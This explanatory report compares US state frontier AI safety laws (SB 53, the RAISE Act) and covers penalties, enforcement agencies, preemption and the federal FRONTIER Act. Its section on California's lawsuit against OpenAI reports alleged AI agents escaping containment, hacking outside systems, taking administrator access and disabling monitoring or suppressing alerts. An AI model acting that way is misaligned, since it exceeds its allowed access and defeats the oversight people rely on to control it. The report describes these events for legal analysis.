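The early RAISE drafts copied SB 1047's broad coverage. Any employee could have told the developer or the Attorney General about an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. A developer that retaliated would have owed each affected employee a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, far less than a highly paid researcher could lose by being dismissed.

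The amended RAISE Act contains nothing similar, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. The loss matters less because New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. It protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety as well as those who report illegal acts, and it covers many individual contractors. The engineer with the missing logs might therefore be better protected if he worked in New York, though most of the companies concerned have their main offices in California.

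Illinois requires large frontier developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and give quarterly summaries to officers and directors. SB 53 already has all of these requirements, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents them as improvements on California's rules. The clearer addition is that covered employees can also call the Illinois Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline.

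## Penalties, agencies and the first lawsuit

If an auditor, an employee or a journalist finds that a developer has broken SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act, the state's Attorney General has to sue the developer to recover the main penalties. Both laws cap those penalties at sums a large developer can easily afford. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 under much older laws that offer stronger remedies.

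### What a violation costs

| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum for a first violation | 10% of the cost of training compute | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for each later violation | 30% of that cost | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| First violation, model costing $100 million to train | $10 million | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
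| First violation, model costing $1 billion to train | $100 million | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Harm or imminent danger required | Yes | No | No | No |
| Law expressly provides for court orders | Yes | Yes | No | No |

SB 1047 would have capped its main penalty at a percentage of the model's training compute cost, calculated at average cloud prices, so the maximum would have risen as developers trained more expensive models. New York's legislators replaced the percentages with fixed sums of $10 million and $30 million, the same amounts SB 1047 would have allowed for a model whose training compute cost $100 million.

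SB 53 as enacted sets penalties by severity, up to $1 million per violation. Some summaries give a maximum of $10 million, which appears to come from an earlier draft. The amended RAISE Act, in the text published by the New York State Senate, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Both laws penalise a large frontier developer for failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a prohibited false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own framework.

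SB 1047 was more lenient than SB 53 in one respect, because its main penalty applied only if the violation had caused harm to people, damage to property, theft, or an imminent threat to public safety. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek a penalty for a missing document even if nobody was in danger.

For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, about the smallest that can face these penalties, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, or about 17.5 hours of revenue. For a company with $20 billion, it is 0.005%, or about 26 minutes. Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a model that cost $100 million to train would have been $10 million, which is 2% of the smaller company's annual revenue and 0.05% of the larger company's. But the larger company could well train a model costing $1 billion, for which the maximum would have been 0.5% of its revenue.

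Suppose the company with $20 billion in annual revenue has promised two more weeks of testing and considers skipping them. It takes in about $770 million every two weeks. If launching early raised revenue for those two weeks by 1%, the company would gain $7.7 million, several times California's maximum penalty for breaking the promise, and it might never get caught. The fine alone probably would not deter it, though bad publicity or a lawsuit under another law could.

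The maximum penalty depends on how courts count violations. If a developer failed to report five incidents, California could seek up to $5 million. New York could seek up to $13 million ($1 million for the first failure and $3 million for each of the other four) if every failure after the first is "subsequent", but only $5 million if the word means a violation committed after a court has penalised the developer. The RAISE Act does not define the term. Neither law settles whether a company that skips a promised weekly check for six months has committed one violation or 26.

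Neither final law expressly lets the Attorney General ask a court to order a developer to change its conduct, but both leave other legal remedies in place. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a breach of almost any other statute can count as an unlawful practice. New York has a similar law against repeated illegality in business. The states can use these laws to seek court orders that their AI statutes do not provide.

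The states may be able to use the same route against smaller frontier developers, which have duties under both AI laws but are exempt from the main penalties. If one of them released a model without a transparency report, California could argue that this was an unlawful business practice and seek an injunction and up to $2,500 per violation.

### Who can sue

Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under SB 53, and the amended RAISE Act expressly creates no private right of action. A person injured after a developer skipped a promised test therefore cannot sue for breach of the framework. A watchdog can only complain to the state, as the Midas Project did over GPT-5.3-Codex. The main exception is that Californian employees can sue if they suffer retaliation for reporting a problem.

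There is a reasonable case for a single enforcer, because frameworks contain many vague sentences and private lawsuits over them would push companies to promise less. But it leaves the law dependent on one elected official, the Attorney General, who has limited staff and many other laws to enforce, and who does not have to explain why a good complaint was ignored.

People who are harmed can still sue under ordinary law. For example, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) combines product liability, negligence and unfair competition claims, and names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Courts had already begun to group such cases by February, when the San Francisco Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) was filed, listing five suits from Los Angeles and San Francisco.

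Negligence law fits these cases better than it fits the risks SB 53 addresses. A claimant normally has to show a loss and prove that the developer's carelessness caused it. Someone who merely faces a higher risk of disaster usually has no claim until the disaster happens. The RAISE Act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible.

Even a company hacked by an AI agent could have difficulty winning a lawsuit against the agent's developer. California's computer crime statute lets the owner of a hacked system sue, but it applies to people who act knowingly, and a developer could argue that none of its staff chose the target. A negligence claim would not require proof that anyone acted knowingly, but the company would still have to show what the developer should have done differently.

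Private claimants who have lost money or property can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, and might cite a breach of SB 53 as the unlawful practice. California courts have allowed such claims for breaches of some statutes that individuals cannot enforce directly. SB 53's phrase "brought only by the Attorney General" refers to civil penalties, so a private claim for an injunction or repayment might still be possible. No court seems to have ruled on this.

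On 12 November 2026, a coalition of online safety and consumer organisations sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). SB 53 contains no power to stop development.

### The agencies behind the two laws

California relies on existing agencies to carry out SB 53. Cal OES receives reports, the Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, and the Attorney General sues violators. None of them can make rules about how detailed a framework must be, and Cal OES cannot fine a developer that fails to report. According to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, the Attorney General's office has been building expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program", but its work extends well beyond frontier models,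 for example to sexually explicit chatbots.

New York created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Cal OES | DIGIT |
| Who can add reporting duties by regulation | Nobody | DIGIT |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years, or sooner if details change |
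| Disclosure of owners | None | Required |
| Charge to developers | None | A share of DIGIT's costs |
| Who sues for the main penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Fines without a lawsuit | None | $1,000 a day for registration failures |

DIGIT's power to make rules could matter more than the penalties. The act specifically mentions rules on further information after an incident, plans for sharing information, and copies of frameworks. If a developer reported an escape in three sentences, a rule could require it to explain the cause a month later. These all concern reporting. A rule requiring a particular safeguard would be much harder to defend, because the act authorises rules to carry out its existing duties and contains no duty to make a model safe.

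From 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of DIGIT's costs. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the act does not let DIGIT reject a statement because a model is dangerous. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information. A full year of fines would total $365,000, or about 0.07% of $500 million in revenue.

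The ownership rules are stricter for private companies. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, it must list everyone who owns at least 5%, or who did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more, so a developer that listed several investors while private might list none after going public. The lists could still help DIGIT work out who controls a developer, and so whose revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold.

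The department will divide DIGIT's costs among large frontier developers "in pro rata shares", but the act does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, number of models or something else. If the office cost $12 million a year and eight developers paid equal shares, each would pay $1.5 million a year, more than the maximum penalty for a first violation. An advantage of this funding over having companies hire their own auditors is that a developer cannot take its money elsewhere if it dislikes the result.

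New York opened its registration portal in November 2026. The Paypers (2026) reports that developers must register by 1 January 2027 and that a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against those that did not.

On the same occasion, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital. The centre will evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. According to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, it will have 80 researchers. They could give New York the technical knowledge to recognise a weak test. But the RAISE Act does not require developers to give the researchers unreleased models, so they may have to rely on models already on the market or on a company's cooperation.

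New York Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement team on 17 November. The AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and provide technical help with other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that the unit appears to be the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI, and that the office was still looking for lawyers to staff it.

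In September James had also urged people working in AI to report dangerous and potentially illegal activity. Such tips could be especially useful in New York, because the RAISE Act requires neither an audit nor an internal channel for whistleblowers.

### California's investigation of OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation after the Hugging Face attack. At the end of September 2026, he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. His office described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company and its models.

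About seven weeks later, on 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. In *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, the California Attorney General's Office accuses the company of answering the office's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The office also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

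If that is true, confidential reporting under SB 53 had not given the state a good picture of what was happening inside the company. A subpoena can demand much more information than SB 53's short incident form, but the state may need a court to enforce it if the company resists.

Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman over ChatGPT on 1 June, before California sued the company. It used consumer protection, negligence, product liability and public nuisance claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). By November, at least eight states were suing over harm to chatbot users, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California's case instead concerns how OpenAI develops and tests its models, including models it has never sold.

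### What the complaint alleges

Bonta's central allegation is that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them without adequate safeguards or monitoring. According to the complaint, the company assured the public that it kept its experiments under strict control, but in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were using other people's systems. Bonta emphasises that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only days after the attack, when Hugging Face told it what had happened.

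OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for almost ten years, and Bonta cites those warnings to argue that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". KPBS reports that OpenAI has also admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

The complaint also alleges that agents attacked or gained unauthorised access to code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI's models allegedly accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. The state claims that in another incident, a swarm of agents obtained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

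Several allegations concern whether OpenAI can supervise its models at all. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites an early October report by OpenAI that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to KPBS.

All of these allegations are untested at this early stage of the case. OpenAI has publicly confirmed the Hugging Face attack, but the claim about a culture that put growth ahead of safety would need support from internal documents or witnesses.

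### Whether the case relies on SB 53

The state is probably not enforcing SB 53 directly. The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances, and press accounts describe only those two claims. The penalties reported by IBTimes UK are also the Unfair Competition Law's $2,500, not SB 53's $1 million. The state could still argue in the body of its unfair competition claim that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful under SB 53.

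Some of the allegations would fit SB 53 quite well. The complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards, and SB 53 prohibits versions of both. The law also bars developers from using policies or contracts to silence employees who assess critical risks.

Under SB 53, however, the state would also have to show that the broken promise was in OpenAI's designated framework, not just in another policy, and that any misleading statement concerned catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. OpenAI could invoke the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A claim based on a failure to report would be even weaker, because Cal OES had testified that the attack did not meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

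The older Unfair Competition Law is broader than SB 53. To prove that a business practice was fraudulent under it, the state generally has to show only that the public was likely to be deceived, whether or not the company intended it. The state can also use the older law to challenge the testing itself as unfair or unlawful, while SB 53 has no general rule that testing must be safe.

SB 53 will have contributed little to the most serious case yet against a frontier developer if the state leaves it out entirely. If the state instead uses SB 53 to prove an unlawful practice, the statute will be more useful, because it supplies specific duties that the state can enforce through an older law with stronger remedies, though SB 53's own penalty would still be the least important part of the case.

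### What the state wants

California wants the court to order OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Such an order would come closer to SB 1047's safety duties than anything in SB 53, but it would bind only OpenAI, and a judge would have to decide what was secure enough.

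KPBS reports that the state is also seeking damages, but the complaint's title page refers to civil penalties and "other equitable relief". IBTimes UK more specifically lists disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and the return of money or property gained through unfair competition.

The penalty of $2,500 applies to each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both named companies, the total would be

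80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. But courts have discretion in counting, and in consumer cases they may count each misleading communication or each customer it reached. If a court found that OpenAI had misled 100,000 customers, the maximum would be $250 million for one defendant. So the lower figure does not necessarily mean a smaller penalty, particularly for statements to the public.

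The nuisance claim is more unusual. A public nuisance, such as pollution or a blocked road, affects a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK reports that the state wants the court to weigh the potential harm from unsafe testing against its social value. California courts have stretched nuisance law before, for example by holding paint companies responsible for lead paint in people's homes.

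OpenAI could answer that lead paint is a lasting physical hazard, whereas Hugging Face stopped the attack within days. But the complaint describes OpenAI's continuing testing and development as the danger, and cites similar attacks that OpenAI and outsiders discovered after the one on Hugging Face. The claim may therefore depend on how much OpenAI has changed its practices. An order to remove the danger will be harder to justify if OpenAI now tests its models in properly isolated systems.

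### OpenAI's reply and the present stage

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab had found. In the statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he added that the company had worked extensively and transparently to address the problem and would continue to engage constructively with the Attorney General's office. The Associated Press reported that he cited published technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals.

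He has a point about other companies, since Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their systems hacked into places they should not have. That may make OpenAI's conduct look less unusual, but it is a weak defence if the conduct was unlawful. The new safeguards could matter more, because a court deciding whether to issue an injunction will consider whether the danger continues.

OpenAI says it has been transparent, which contradicts the state's account of the subpoenas. Both could be partly right, because a company can publish a long report on one attack and still withhold details of dozens of smaller incidents.

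The case is at its earliest stage, and no court has ruled on either claim. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, published about a week after the filing, mentions no further steps in the case.

There is no sign that California has imposed a penalty under SB 53 since the law took effect in January 2026. The Attorney General can recover a penalty only through a civil action, which would normally leave a public court record. Legal 500 reports that attorneys general pursuing AI companies have generally relied on broader consumer protection laws. New York could not have penalised anyone under the RAISE Act in 2026, because the Act's duties begin on 1 January 2027.

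## Whether a state may regulate frontier AI developers

Opponents of state AI laws often argue both that states have no power to regulate frontier developers and that doing so would be unwise even if they could. These arguments need separate answers, because a judge who thinks SB 53 is bad policy must still uphold it if California had the power to pass it, and Congress can override a state law even if it is constitutional.

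States have a general power to protect the health and safety of their residents. A developer that wants to overturn SB 53 or the RAISE Act therefore has to find something in federal law that takes this power away. It could argue that the state law burdens interstate commerce, that it forces companies to speak, or that federal law displaces it. No court appears to have ruled yet on these arguments against either law.

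### The burden on interstate commerce

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that states may not unduly obstruct such commerce, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. They nearly always strike down a state law that favours local businesses over outside ones. If a law treats both alike, courts apply the test from Pike v. Bruce Church (1970) and uphold the law unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

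The leading modern case is National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs born to tightly confined sows, wherever farmers raised them. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork but produce very little of it, so most of the cost fell on other states. The Supreme Court rejected the producers' argument that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. A majority also rejected their claim under Pike. Some of those justices thought judges could not weigh farmers' costs against moral and health benefits, while others thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden on interstate commerce.

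SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework looks mild compared with the pork law, under which farmers had to rebuild barns. A developer can write a framework without changing how it trains a model. Even if the framework, reports and lawyers cost $5 million a year, that would be about 1% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold.

The requirement to submit quarterly summaries of risks from internal use is more vulnerable to challenge. The pork law applied to meat sold in California, whereas SB 53 has no territorial limit. Read literally, it would require a company that trained and used its model entirely in Texas, and had no customers in California, to report to Cal OES. The Court in Ross left open challenges to laws that directly regulate dealings with no connection to the state. A judge would probably interpret SB 53 to exclude the Texan company and leave the duty in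 place for everyone else. The RAISE Act avoids this problem because it covers only models with some connection to New York.

New York's act is open to a different challenge because it exempts academic research at universities in the state. The Supreme Court held in Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison (1997) that the rule against favouring locals also covers non-profits, so a Massachusetts university could object if it ever trained a frontier model and made it available in New York. But a court could extend or remove the exemption and leave the rest of the act in force.

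xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made the commerce argument against a Colorado law in April 2026. The law required developers of AI used in important decisions, such as hiring and health care, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), xAI complained that it covered any system affecting even one Colorado resident, wherever the company had built it. After Ross, effects outside the state are not enough on their own. xAI's claim under Pike was more plausible than the same claim against SB 53 would be, because Colorado also put duties on the many businesses that use AI.

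### Published risk reports as compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make individuals or companies speak. When a law dictates what a company must say, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

Courts apply a test that is much easier for the state to meet when a law requires certain commercial disclosures. Under Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), a state can require a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. The outcome often depends on which test the court chooses.

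Two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, would help a developer that challenged SB 53. In X Corp. v. Bonta, the court considered a state law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and misinformation. It found that the law probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies reveal opinions on controversial subjects. In NetChoice v. Bonta, the court objected to a requirement that companies report on whether their online services might expose children to harmful material. SB 53 similarly requires developers to describe their policies on a contested subject in a safety framework.

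Parts of SB 53's transparency report are safe under either decision because they are plainly factual, such as a model's release date and supported languages. The summary of catastrophic risk assessments is harder to classify because it can include both facts about a test, such as "the model completed seven of the twenty steps", and judgements, such as "the remaining risk is acceptable". A developer could argue that the idea of catastrophic risk from AI is itself controversial, and that the law makes developers discuss their products in the state's terms.

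California can reasonably reply that SB 53 lets the developer choose its own thresholds, so a company that considers the danger negligible can say so. The reports also concern physical harm from a product, so they are more like safety information about a drug or a chemical plant than opinions about what people may post online. This argument should probably succeed for test results and descriptions of safeguards, but the Ninth Circuit's decisions make the outcome uncertain for the more evaluative passages.

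If a court applied strict scrutiny anyway, California could easily show that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. It would be harder to show that companies need to publish their assessments, since they could instead send them to the state confidentially. Incident reports are easier to defend because they go only to Cal OES and mostly contain facts about an event.

The ban on false statements is mostly secure, since the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. But SB 53's ban could also apply to what an executive says in testimony to legislators or in an interview about AI policy. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and a developer could cite that decision to defend statements made outside commerce. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would reduce the risk that the ban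 conflicts with the First Amendment.

Dropping SB 1047's duty of care had mixed effects on the legal risk. A law that consists largely of required documents is more open to a free-speech challenge than a duty to test carefully and secure a model, which mainly regulates conduct. But SB 53 does not require a developer to change any model's answers, so it avoids xAI's main complaint about Colorado's law, that compliance would mean "redesigning, retraining, or constraining the Grok model" to change what it said.

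### What the Colorado case settled

The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit on 24 April. It argued that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies guard against unintended discrimination while allowing some discrimination to promote diversity, according to CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads its civil rights division, called this the department's first constitutional challenge in an AI case, Fox News' *Trump DOJ jumps into Musk xAI court battle* reports.

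That claim would be useless against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which do not mention race, sex or diversity. Other states would have learned more from a ruling on xAI's arguments about commerce and speech, but Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled. Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on 14 May. The lawsuit may have helped persuade the state to replace the law, although Polis had worried about the original's effect on innovation since he signed it in 2024.

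The Justice Department later supported xAI against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which use AI to make fake nude images. In August, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a federal judge was considering whether to block the ban. A decision about fake images would be only a rough guide to how courts would treat published safety reports.

### What it takes to preempt a state law

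Under the Constitution, valid federal law prevails over state law. Congress can displace state rules expressly or by implication. It does so by implication when it regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state rules, when a company could not obey both the federal and state laws, or when the state law would obstruct Congress's purpose.

Wyeth v. Levine (2009) concerned a musician who lost her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug and sued the manufacturer under state law for inadequate warnings. The company replied that the federal drug regulator had approved its label. The Supreme Court ruled for the musician because the company could have strengthened the warning without breaking federal law. It also refused to defer to the regulator's statement that federal law preempted such lawsuits.

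By the same reasoning, federal law does not preempt SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer can file a report with Cal OES and still obey every federal law, and Congress has passed no frontier AI statute whose purpose the report could obstruct. A federal agency can preempt state law by regulation, but only within the authority Congress has given it, as the Court held in Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC (1986).

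People who disagree about AI policy mostly agree that Congress, not the president, has the power to preempt state laws. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, said preemption authority "ultimately lies" with Congress (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, argued that "an executive order can't block states" (quoted in Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The serious threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act is therefore a federal statute.

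### The moratorium of 2025

House Republicans tried to block state AI laws through the budget bill of 2025. The original text, quoted by Hung (2026), barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" for ten years. The bill became law on 4 July 2025 without this clause. If the clause had stayed in, California and New York could not have enforced their frontier AI laws until July 2035, and Congress would have put no federal safety rules in their place.

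In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas backed a version that would instead have taken federal funding from states that enforced AI rules, according to *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025). California could have kept SB 53 under that version by giving up the funding. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, through an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican.

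Republican efforts to preempt state AI laws continued after the vote. In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). That attempt also failed. By the following March, they were planning to attach it to a package of bills on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

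### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. It gave several agencies a part in opposing state AI laws:

- the Justice Department would set up a task force to challenge them in court;
- the Commerce Department would identify "onerous" laws within 90 days and withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them;
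- the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would issue a policy statement on state laws that affect "truthful outputs";
- the Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard.

None of this suspended SB 53, which took effect three weeks later. The task force needs a legal argument that a judge will accept. An agency normally cannot add conditions to federal grants without authority from Congress, and even a lawful funding cut would leave the state law in force.

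The Justice Department formed its task force in January 2026, but the Commerce Department's list and the two commissions' work were still stalled in May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a four-page legislative framework, which had no legal force.

On 1 July, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on its proposed statement. It claims that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" so far as it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Colorado had already repealed that law (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC had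 no authority to preempt state law. Even if EPIC is wrong, the FTC's theory concerns states forcing models to give untruthful answers, which has little bearing on a duty to publish test results.

The federal government does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. It may have had more effect by putting political pressure on Utah, which had not yet passed such a law. Utah's HB 286, written by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, had the same compute threshold, $500 million revenue test and 15-day reporting deadline as SB 53. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

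### The Obernolte-Trahan draft of June 2026

The first detailed proposal to replace the state laws came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On 4 June they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have blocked state laws "specifically targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office. States could still have regulated how people used AI, and generally applicable laws would have stayed in force.

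SB 53 is hard to sort into these categories. A duty to assess a model that the developer uses internally seems to concern development, but requiring a report when a model is deployed might count as regulating deployment. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" under the draft. That suggests the sponsors meant to replace those laws with the draft's own rules on frameworks, incidents and audits.

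The draft met opposition from both sides. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that technology companies would use the clause to challenge state laws in court. Their fear was reasonable, because "development" is a vague word and companies would have had three years to test how broadly it applied.

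### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into separate bills and introduced its safety provisions on 23 July as the *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill borrows heavily from SB 53, including the 10^26 threshold and most of the definition of catastrophic risk, but it would require much more of large developers than either state does.

| | SB 53 and RAISE Act as amended | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
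|---|---|---|
| Heavier duties begin at | Over $500 million revenue in the preceding year | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| Content of frameworks | Listed topics | Minimum requirements set by a Commerce Department official |
| Loss of control, or theft of weights | Reportable only if someone is hurt | Reportable without any injury |
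| Audit | None | Yearly check that the developer followed its framework |
| Judgement of whether safeguards are adequate | None | By a licensed independent body, for the very largest developers |
| Power to stop a model | None | Temporary orders by the Secretary of Commerce for imminent catastrophic risk |
| Main penalty | Up to $1 million per violation ($3 million for later ones in New York) | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

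The July attack on Hugging Face would probably have been reportable under this bill, because a loss of control counts even if nobody is injured. The bill would also cover more companies that spend heavily before they have much revenue, but the laboratory with $5 billion in investment and almost no sales would not face the heavier duties until its revenue over three years passed $50 million. The official in charge could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

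In return, states could not adopt or enforce any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The word "enforce" suggests that the clause covers existing laws, and the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the clause's targets. California could still argue that SB 53's duties are not "new", because they came before the federal act.

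The clause would therefore remove both states' rules on frameworks, transparency reports and incidents. It would probably end New York's registration scheme too, since the bill treats compulsory registration as part of the audit area. SB 53's whistleblower rules have a good chance of surviving because they protect reports by employees, while the clause covers disclosures by developers. California's case against OpenAI could also continue, because the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law apply to businesses of every kind.

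State attorneys general could opt in to receive federal incident and audit reports, and could sue for the federal penalties. A state that lost its own law might therefore still be able to enforce a stricter federal one.

Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks, but the preemption clause has no delayed start date, so California could apparently lose the power to enforce SB 53's framework duty up to a year before the federal duty replaced it. Unlike the June draft's version, the clause also has no expiry date, so states would not regain their powers if the federal rules proved weak.

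Some critics of the earlier draft thought the trade had improved. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI, praised the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement on Capitol Releases but still wanted changes to the text.

### The rewrite after the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. From January, they will have at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

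On 19 November, Trahan published a new summary of the FRONTIER Act that called for "floor preemption", meaning that the federal rules would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also widen incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

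A floor would not necessarily preserve the state laws as they stand. New York's 72-hour deadline, for example, is stricter than the 15 days in the June draft, but its definition of an incident is narrower than the FRONTIER Act's. If courts compared the laws clause by clause, New York might keep its deadline but lose its definition. If they compared the reporting systems as a whole, it is unclear which one they would find "more protective". Unless the bill specifies how to compare the laws and who does so, companies will have to find out through lawsuits.

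The election makes a broad moratorium much less likely but does not guarantee a federal floor. Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 normally needed to end debate in the Senate. Trump has sought to override state AI laws since 2025, so he could well veto a bill that let the stricter ones stand. Democrats have far fewer than the 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate needed to overcome a veto. If Congress and the president cannot agree, SB 53 and the RAISE Act remain in force.

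### Meeting a federal standard instead of a state one

California and New York prepared for federal rules on only one subject, incident reporting. Each state can accept a federal standard in place of its own if the federal one is equivalent or stricter. In California, Cal OES must first designate the standard, which can be a law, regulation or guidance document and must be intended to detect, assess or reduce catastrophic risk.

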